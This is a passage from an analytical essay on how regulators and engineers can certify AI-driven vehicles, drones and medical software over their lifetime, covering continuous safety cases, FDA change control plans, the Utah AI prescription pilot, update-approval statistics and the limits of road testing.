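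In their worked example, a drone and a wheeled delivery robot share an area. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is, and it could land on the robot. The probability that the flying drone loses the connection at a given step is *p*₁, and the probability that a grounded drone regains it is *p*₂. The designers write the requirement in a formal language as "no crash until the drone reaches its goal". For any values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, software can then calculate the flight plan most likely to meet the requirement, and how likely that is.

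At first the designers know little about *p*₁ or *p*₂. They might assume that both depend on signal strength and are equal, in which case the best plan succeeds at least about 93% of the time. This assumption is crude because the drone spends a share *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of its time on the ground in the long run, so equal probabilities would keep it grounded half the time however good the signal was. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the early-phase model and recalculate with two separate parameters. They might end up with a measurable condition, such as that *p*₁ must not exceed 0.15.

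The same drone could meet this condition in a suburb and fail it in a city, where dense concrete and steel buildings weaken the signal. The designers could fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. They could also have the drone land only on roofs, which the robot cannot reach. The plan then succeeds whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, but the drone may have to hover so long, waiting for the robot to leave the delivery point, that the model must include its battery as a new parameter.

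Dynamic certification is attractive because it replaces a vague worry about context with a number that people can keep measuring. The example is simpler than real life, though, because the designers knew from the start that the drone might land on the robot. They would not learn from more data on *p*₁ that it might also land on a child. Transitional testing could reveal that danger only if someone tried the right situation. Leahy and colleagues observe that engineers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

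Bakirtzis and colleagues expect operators to reduce monitoring gradually as they learn how the system behaves. That makes sense for learning about the drone, which stays the same. But if developers build concrete towers in the suburb five years later, *p*₁ will rise, possibly after operators have stopped measuring it. They would need to keep at least that measurement running.

### From dynamic safety cases to continuous assurance

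*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a standard under which engineers should examine any change in a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case. Engineers did not yet have a good way to follow this rule. One change could force many others across linked requirements, arguments and evidence, and engineers had to find them all in badly structured documents.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed that engineers keep a system's safety case current for as long as the system is in use. They worked from an aviation example and wanted organisations to manage safety proactively. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* credits them with the idea of re-evaluating design-time safety assumptions while the system runs. It combines that idea with a safety case built from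 connected modules, which makes a complex and frequently changing system easier to handle.

The proposal conflicted with the traditional view, summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument was invalid from the beginning if it needs updating after the system enters service. This is fair when engineers missed an assumption that was already false at release, such as Boeing's about how quickly pilots would react, but not when they stated an assumption openly and it held for years before it failed. Treating both as mistakes also gives engineers a reason not to check whether their assumptions still hold.

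Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed procedure in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, using the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. Engineers label the claims in the safety case that depend on conditions during operation and link each one to a monitor. After an update, they sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first based on cost and importance for safety. The researchers have so far implemented only the pre-release part, in which a tool rewrites sections of the safety case when verification results change.

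In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues extend the idea to vehicles, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. They call certification from a pre-deployment snapshot "poorly matched to the lifecycle of these systems" and want continuous assurance cases instead, in which evidence from operation can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. They would also let a learned controller act only while the monitored conditions hold, and have a simpler, verified controller take over when they don't. But they still list the rules for revising claims among the problems that need research. Eleven years after the 2015 paper, engineers have a clear idea of what a living safety case should contain, but they agree much less on how a particular observation should change it.

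### The Enemy of Good

Engineers can gather evidence from operation only after deploying a system, which Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated the consequences of delaying deployment. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

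RAND researchers compared releasing autonomous vehicles early with waiting to perfect them, across 500 scenarios. In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

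| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect, about 90% better |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Already achieved |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The study assumes that deployment speeds improvement, since cars that drive more miles in more conditions give developers more to learn from. Waiting came close to matching early release only when the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. The model does not test whether deployment speeds improvement. According to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions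 and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

In a rough calculation where adoption and safety rise in straight lines and road deaths otherwise stay constant, early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives as late release, close to RAND's ratio. If the early cars stayed only 10% safer, they would save less than a quarter as many lives as the late ones. The case for early release therefore depends on improvements that have not yet happened when the decision is made. Each improvement is also an update that puts earlier results in doubt, so anyone who accepts RAND's argument has a strong reason to want the cars verified throughout operation.

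The model also assumes that the safety of the first cars is known. Koopman and Wagner object that it will be uncertain, and that early release is tolerable only if feedback from operation can reliably reduce the uncertainty quickly. Cars released as 10% safer might be 10% more dangerous. Said (2017) reports in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that the model left out hacking.

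Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing autonomous cars as soon as they became safer than the average driver. Kalra feared that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the study.

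Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that estimates of lives saved by driverless cars draw attention away from other ways of making roads safer. The model lets users vary how safe ordinary cars become, but it only compares release dates for driverless cars, so it cannot show whether they are the best way to prevent deaths.

### Whether a revisable status can be failed

A sceptic may suspect that a system can never fail verification if its status is always under revision. When a car does something dangerous, the company can call the event useful data, amend the safety case and keep operating. RAND's argument increases this temptation because it treats road experience as a source of improvement.

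Writing down in advance what would reopen a claim is the best way to prevent people from later describing a failing score as a success. In the procedure that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, engineers can give a claim a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95. If the score drops below that minimum, even to 0.93, the claim reopens and someone has to review it. A claim also reopens when a monitor detects that an assumption about the sensors or controls has failed.

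But reopening a claim does not by itself stop the robot, and the procedure lets engineers adjust the monitors' thresholds in light of new evidence. An operator that could lower the minimum after seeing its score, for example to 0.90 after scoring 0.93, could always pass. The consequence of falling below the minimum also has to be fixed beforehand, and someone other than the operator should have to approve a lower threshold.

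Under dynamic certification, a suitable consequence is to remove the affected pair. If the drone's permission to fly in a city required *p*₁ to stay at or below 0.15 and it was measured at 0.20, the permission would end. The operator could fit a better radio and apply again, but could not keep flying over the city in the meantime. A measured rate of lost connections is also harder to manipulate than a confidence score, which depends partly on how engineers choose to weigh the evidence.

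## The case for approving future changes in advance

Suppose a company retrains its model every month. Under a strict release gate, it would need twelve approvals a year, and under continuous verification it would have to keep renewing evidence that the next update would put in doubt. The third position avoids much of this work by having the regulator decide once, before release, whether to approve the product, a range of future changes, and a procedure for testing those changes.

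Under this arrangement, the regulator uses its leverage before launch. The operator also has a harder time lowering a threshold after missing it, because the two agree on the threshold before either has seen a result. But the regulator gives up the chance to examine each new version. It approves a method instead, and a flaw in that method can affect every later update.

### Change control plans for medical software

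The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic programs as medical devices. It traditionally approved only locked models, which do not change after approval, and reviewed each update separately. In April 2019 it proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits for review along with the product. The FDA published its first final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Because this is guidance, manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

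A plan has three parts, which can be illustrated with ContaCT, a real program that examines brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist if it suspects one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that ContaCT detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. It suggests that the maker might later want to train the program on more images. A hypothetical plan for doing so would begin with a description of modifications, for example that the maker will retrain the same network on more scans from the same types of scanner.

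The second part is the modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For ContaCT, the protocol would specify which scans the maker must keep out of training for use in testing, what retraining may alter, what scores the new version must reach, and how hospitals will receive it. The last part, the impact assessment, weighs benefits against risks. A version that catches more blockages might also send specialists more false alarms, and the maker would have to explain how it would limit those alarms.

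The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that a company can skip a new submission only if it makes the change exactly as the plan prescribes. If the ContaCT team also wanted to accept scans from a new type of machine, it would have to make a new submission to FDA.

Deciding how wide to make the envelope is difficult. Feng and colleagues expect companies to include as many changes as FDA allows, since each change they leave out may require another submission. But if the envelope is wide, the regulator has to judge tests for products nobody has built yet. A very narrow envelope is easy to judge but saves little work.

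FDA had authorised such plans well before it finished the guidance. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a change control plan for future modifications.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider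 determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Under the European rule, providers of many kinds of high-risk system carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company can then define its own future changes, assess them and release them without any outside body approving the plan. This is a much weaker check than FDA review in the United States, although authorities can still demand the documents later.

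Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Staged release in Utah

A regulator can also agree in advance to changes in supervision. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The system uses a questionnaire and photographs of the face to choose from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

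ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a human. The company's post describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews and then a weekly sample.

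The company cannot loosen supervision by itself. Each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires any amendment to the safety protocol to be in writing and signed by all parties. The pilot is stricter than a change control plan because the parties agree in advance only on the evidence required, and a state official makes a new decision at each step.

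If reviewers find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3%. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. With no errors in 500 cases, the bound is about 0.6%. These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the company does not change the model along the way. If it released three versions during the first 500 cases, the last version would have handled only some of them.

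A system passes if it agrees with physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases. If it disagreed in 5, the 95% upper bound on its true disagreement rate would be about 10%. The test is still useful for screening. Nolla Health reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would pass only about 6% of the time.

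The requirement of no serious adverse events is less informative. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription, so a lack of injuries shows that the system is safe when combined with physician review. The second stage is the first to provide evidence about the system acting alone, and 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. A system that seriously injured one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of injuring none of 500. Much of the pilot's safety therefore comes from the choice of acne creams, which seldom injure anyone, and the same three stages would protect patients poorly if the system prescribed heart drugs.

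The results also depend on who does the reviewing. Nolla Health's chief medical adviser belongs to the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. A similar problem arose in Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot's early results rested on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state began an independent review. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Nolla Health says it worked with the board before its own launch.

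The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. This is true, but the pilot does so on purpose, because patients would still wait almost as long if a physician had to approve every prescription. Whether the sample is big enough matters more. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 100 of them, a mistake that affected 1% of prescriptions would appear in the sample in about 63% of months, which may be good enough for low-risk drugs such as acne cream.

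Utah may extend this approach to other clinical AI. A draft law that the state published on 24 November 2026 would create a class of systems that act under an approved written protocol before a clinician reviews the case. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient. By that definition, only the acne pilot's first stage includes meaningful review. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke, quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

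### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

The most serious technical objection to advance approval is that every update can pass its test while the product gets steadily worse. Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. A new drug may win approval if trials show it is not much worse than an existing one. If each later drug only has to be not much worse than the one before it, patients can end up with a drug that does very little. Feng and colleagues argue that the danger is greater for software because companies can produce new versions quickly and easily.

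Their analysis starts by defining an acceptable update. Medical tests usually have at least two measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A new version is an acceptable replacement for an old one if it meets two conditions:

1. On every measure, the new score is at least the old score minus *ε*.
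2. On at least one measure, the new score is higher than the old one.

The non-inferiority margin, *ε*, is the most performance a new version can lose and still count as no worse. A margin is useful because changes often involve trade-offs. A margin of zero would rule out a version of ContaCT that caught many more blockages but raised a few more false alarms.

But a margin also means that version B can be an acceptable replacement for A, and C for B, even when C is not an acceptable replacement for A. Feng and colleagues built an example that exploits this. With a margin of 0.05, each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measures switch roles at each update. Each measure therefore falls by 0.0125 every two updates. The table shows the results for a test that starts at 0.80 on both measures.

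| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against the version before | Acceptable against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |
| Update 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | Yes | No |
| Update 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | Yes | No |

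Each update uses only a small part of the 0.05 margin, but after twenty updates the test misses 325 of every 1,000 ill people instead of 200. This can happen without the company intending it, for example if it simplifies its product, replaces an expensive measurement with a cheap one, or repeatedly fits its model too closely to the training data.

Chance makes the problem worse, because regulators and companies can only estimate an update's performance. A statistical test at the usual 5% level will pass an unacceptable update up to 5% of the time, so a company that submits twenty unacceptable updates could expect about one to pass by chance.

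### Policies for approving updates

Feng and colleagues compared several rules that a change control plan might contain. The simplest is to approve every update. Another, probably the one most people would suggest, is to test each update against the most recently approved version. A third is to test each update against the first version, which a company might defend by arguing that the regulator already found that version good enough.

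They also designed two policies that limit errors over a long run of updates. Both require an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. In the deterioration case, these policies would block update 2 because it is worse than the original on both measures.

One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. Each round of testing uses up some of the permitted error, which the company gets back when the round drops out of the window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals over 15 periods. Fifteen separate tests at the usual 5% level could allow up to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, nearly four times the limit. Dividing the limit equally would leave about 0.013 for each update, so each would need considerably stronger evidence.

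The other policy lets a company earn a larger budget through real progress. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions that outperform the previous benchmark with no margin allowed. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable against each other.

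All the tests use data that the company collects after proposing a version, so the company cannot have trained that version on the test cases.

The researchers simulated each policy 50 times in several settings. In one, updates gradually got worse, as in the table above. In another, they improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, the company retrained the same type of model on a growing dataset, and in a fourth, every update was a large improvement. The results for sensitivity are below, and those for specificity were similar.

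| Policy | Worsening updates: final score | Ups and downs: final score | Growing data: average score | Large improvements: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
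| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Limit bad approvals relative to progress | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

Comparing each update with the previous version failed when updates kept getting worse. After only about nine approved updates, sensitivity had fallen by 0.073, more than the margin of 0.05. Comparing each update with the first version prevented this but worked poorly when performance went up and down. Once the product had improved well beyond its original level, an update much worse than the current version could still pass because it only had to match the original, which was no longer in use. The two policies with error control avoided both failures.

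### The price in speed

Error control can delay improvements, because patients keep getting the older version while a better one waits for evidence. In the setting with growing data, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 0.922. Comparing each update with the last version reduced this to 0.840, and adding error control reduced it to 0.825. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting for any statistical test at all, and the extra protection against gradual decline added little to it.

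Error control lowered the score relatively more when every update was a large improvement. Testing against the last version scored 0.019 lower than approving everything, and limiting the number of bad approvals lowered the score by another 0.018. All of the updating policies had nearly equal scores by the end of the run, so the loss came from reaching the better version later.

A regulator has to choose an approval policy before seeing a company's updates. Approving everything would make sense if the regulator knew that all the updates were good. In these simulations, however, that policy was disastrous when the updates were bad, so error control looks like a reasonable precaution.

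This kind of protection cannot last forever at full strength. If the window covers the product's whole life, the company uses up its error budget and never regains it, so approvals eventually become almost impossible. If the window is short, small errors can accumulate over the years. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The envelope would therefore expire, which brings advance approval closer to the other two positions and is probably wise in any case.

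### When the population changes

All of these guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when patients change, and found that the error control still worked if performance rose and fell over time but the ranking of the versions stayed the same. It failed when the ranking kept changing, because a version that was worse on average could look better during the months of the test. In that setting, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. They advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy.

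This is an awkward limitation, since a changing population is one of the main reasons to retrain a model. In a follow-up, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaced the fixed policy with one that adapts. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, including approving everything, repeated statistical testing, and a cautious strategy designed for hostile conditions. After each period it reduces the weight of each strategy according to how badly that strategy would have performed:

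new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−*λ* × loss)

Here *λ* controls how fast the method learns, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With *λ* = 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.3 would shrink by about 27% in one period relative to the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.1. Weight moves towards strategies that approve good updates quickly if the population is stable, and towards more cautious ones if it keeps shifting.

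The method is safe because the software can abstain from making a prediction and instead refer the patient to a doctor or for another test. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss *δ*. One of the strategies always abstains, so the method can fall back on it when every available model performs badly. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss over the whole period will not exceed *δ* plus a margin. The proof assumes that the population changes gradually enough that no model's expected loss jumps more than a fixed amount above its recent average.

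With twelve strategies to choose from, the method matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulated settings, although the best fixed strategy differed from one setting to another. The proven guarantee was much weaker than these results. Feng set the penalty for abstaining equal to the first model's expected loss and the margin at 60% of that loss, so the proof allowed an average loss up to 1.6 times the first model's.

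Feng also tried the method on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. Every quarter, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. The loss of a locked model, which was never updated, rose slowly from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the adaptive method about 0.08. On a second data set, ten years of Yelp reviews, the locked model's error in predicting star ratings grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated statistical testing did best on the reviews, and the adaptive method did nearly as well.

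A simpler rule beat the adaptive method on both real data sets. The adaptive method still has a use because nobody could have known in advance which simple rule would win, but so far its only advantage on real data is that it protects against choosing a poor one. The hospital had also shifted the dates in its records at random within a year to protect privacy, which would have blurred any sudden change.

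The guarantee has other gaps. It covers an average over time, so performance could be terrible for one month if other months were good. It also covers a single measure, so performance could fall for one group of patients while the total held steady. It requires correct answers for a representative sample of cases in every period, but for some tests those answers come late or never. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose makers compare its predictions with diagnoses made within the next 30 months. Abstaining also has to be reasonably safe. A hospital can usually ask a doctor to look at a scan, but a driverless car on a motorway has to act even when its model abstains.

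A regulator may also find it hard to accept that the adaptive method can blend the predictions of several versions and change the blend each period. The regulator then has no named version to verify and relies almost entirely on the mathematics of the procedure and the quality of the incoming data.

### Where the three positions part

The disagreement between the three positions depends largely on practical questions, starting with how much a test before release can show and how much of the result still holds after an update. If engineers could easily establish that most of an old result still held for a retrained model, a regulator could realistically review every version and would have little need to approve changes in advance. If almost none of the result holds, a maker facing a strict gate must either run a new trial for each update or hardly ever improve the product.

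The case for continuous verification depends on monitoring that detects when a verification result no longer holds, before people are hurt. Advance approval needs such monitoring too, because its tests use data from operation and lose their guarantees if the population changes without anyone noticing. The positions disagree about who should act on a warning. Under advance approval, much of that duty falls on the company, which follows a plan it wrote itself.

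Whether any of these arrangements makes people safer is also unsettled. Because a strict gate can delay a better model and a loose plan can let a good one get worse, the answer may well differ between a car, software that reads medical scans and a general-purpose AI model.

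## What can be shown before release and how much survives a change

Testing finds common failures quickly, but fatal failures are rare. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show before release that its driverless car was no deadlier than this, a company could drive the car until it had covered enough miles without a death to be convincing.

### The 275-million-mile test

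Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. As with a run of error-free prescriptions in the Utah pilot, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). The company keeps driving until a car exactly as deadly as the human average would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

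e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*p*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. This follows from *n* = −ln(0.05)/*p*, where −ln(0.05) is about 3 and *p* is 1.09 in 100 million. It also estimates that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

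The 95% confidence level means that a car deadlier than human drivers has less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. The test also fails many safe cars. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Once a death occurs, the company has to estimate a rate, which takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all for 95% confidence:

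| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

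A company can therefore test claims about crashes, and some claims about injuries, before release. It cannot test claims about deaths with a small test fleet.

Fleets have grown since 2016, and by the same arithmetic 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But a company running 2,000 driverless cars on public streets has already released them. If it kept a human supervisor in every car, its engineers would have to work out which interventions had prevented a death. Either way, the company could not change the software during that time, because the calculation assumes that *p* stays constant.

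### Earlier limits on testing

Engineers had already met this problem in aviation. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one computer until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 of them until one failed would take 114 years.

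They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the flight-computer standard after 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd bug.

The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that makes one decision a day if each decision takes a tenth of a second to test. It doesn't help much with a flight-control computer that already processes ten inputs a second. In both cases, someone still has to determine the right answer for every test.

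*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An assessor with no other evidence would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Better statistical methods cannot remove this limit, because it comes from a lack of evidence.

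Cars have an easier target than airliners. At 25 mph, human driving results in about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 270 times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours that engineers often quote for airliners. A large enough fleet can eventually gather enough evidence for a comparison with the human rate, but not before release.

Aviation guidance left out numerical limits on software errors and instead prescribed good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell well short of the assurance needed. They preferred designs in which no single program has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. A driverless car could likewise have a simple emergency-braking system that works independently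 of the learned software.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Such a backup system is also evidence, but the 275-million-mile test doesn't count it. An assessor can include it by using Bayesian statistics, which start with a degree of belief, called a prior, and update it as data arrive. But a complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

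*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a case where an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only just deadlier than human drivers, since a few million miles of testing would expose a much deadlier one.

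The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies them by e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*), where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it. So:

*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence (odds of 1 to 9), the distance rises to 476 million miles.

The saving comes entirely from the prior, so a regulator should mainly question the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would base it on verification of simple backup systems and on past experience with similar ones. That is reasonable for a device that stops the car when an obstacle is close, but harder to defend for the network that identifies obstacles. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers make strong claims for their development methods and seldom have the evidence to support them.

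Strong prior confidence also makes deaths count more heavily against a car, because they are hard to reconcile with the belief that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles under RAND's method and 79 billion under the conservative method.

The quality of the data also matters. Suppose a log shows that a car's safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions but does not record which were missed hazards and which were needless braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Recording the type of mistake can be hard because, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens,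 engineers cannot observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. They have to simulate what would have happened.

### Simulation and scenario tests

The usual reply to RAND's figure is that a company can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, a car would have to drive about 3 billion miles to meet 3,000 such children, but a simulator can stage 3,000 encounters overnight. If the car hits nobody in the simulator, its chance of hitting a child in any one encounter is probably below 0.1%. At one encounter per million miles, that limits deaths from this danger to one per billion miles even if every collision is fatal, or about 9% of the overall death rate with human drivers.

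This argument relies on three assumptions:

- The engineers know how often the encounter happens. If children run out ten times as often as they think, the limit is ten times higher and this one danger could cause nearly as many deaths as human drivers do in total.
- The simulated child looks and moves enough like a real one. A network that reliably detects rendered children may do worse with a wet camera lens and a child in a dark coat.
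- The list of dangerous situations is nearly complete. A situation that nobody listed adds nothing to the calculated risk, however often it kills people.

Salako and Muhammad note that methods for speeding up exposure to rare events typically need a validated simulation model or other inputs that are just as hard to obtain. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. That is 36 times RAND's figure, so simulation would have settled the question years ago if a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one.

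Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests, but thought that even these might not establish safety before release. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, still treats proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophes and uses Bayesian methods instead.

A company could settle much of this dispute by publishing its simulator's predictions for the rate of each kind of injury crash before releasing a fixed version, then comparing them with what happened on the road. About 125 million miles would be enough to measure an injury rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. If the predictions held up for several versions in several cities, regulators would have good reason to trust the simulator's predictions about deaths. If they were often wrong by a factor of three, simulation would still be useful for finding defects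 but could not put a credible limit on rare ones. The first release could not benefit, because the comparison requires a car already in service.

### What a proof about a neural network establishes

Both driving and simulation sample some of the situations a car may meet. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as follows, where *f* is the network, *X* is the set of inputs and *ψ* is the required property:

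for every *x* in *X*, *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds

Researchers most often study local robustness. They take one photograph that the network correctly labels "pedestrian" and try to prove that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by any amount within a small limit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so there are too many combinations to test them all.

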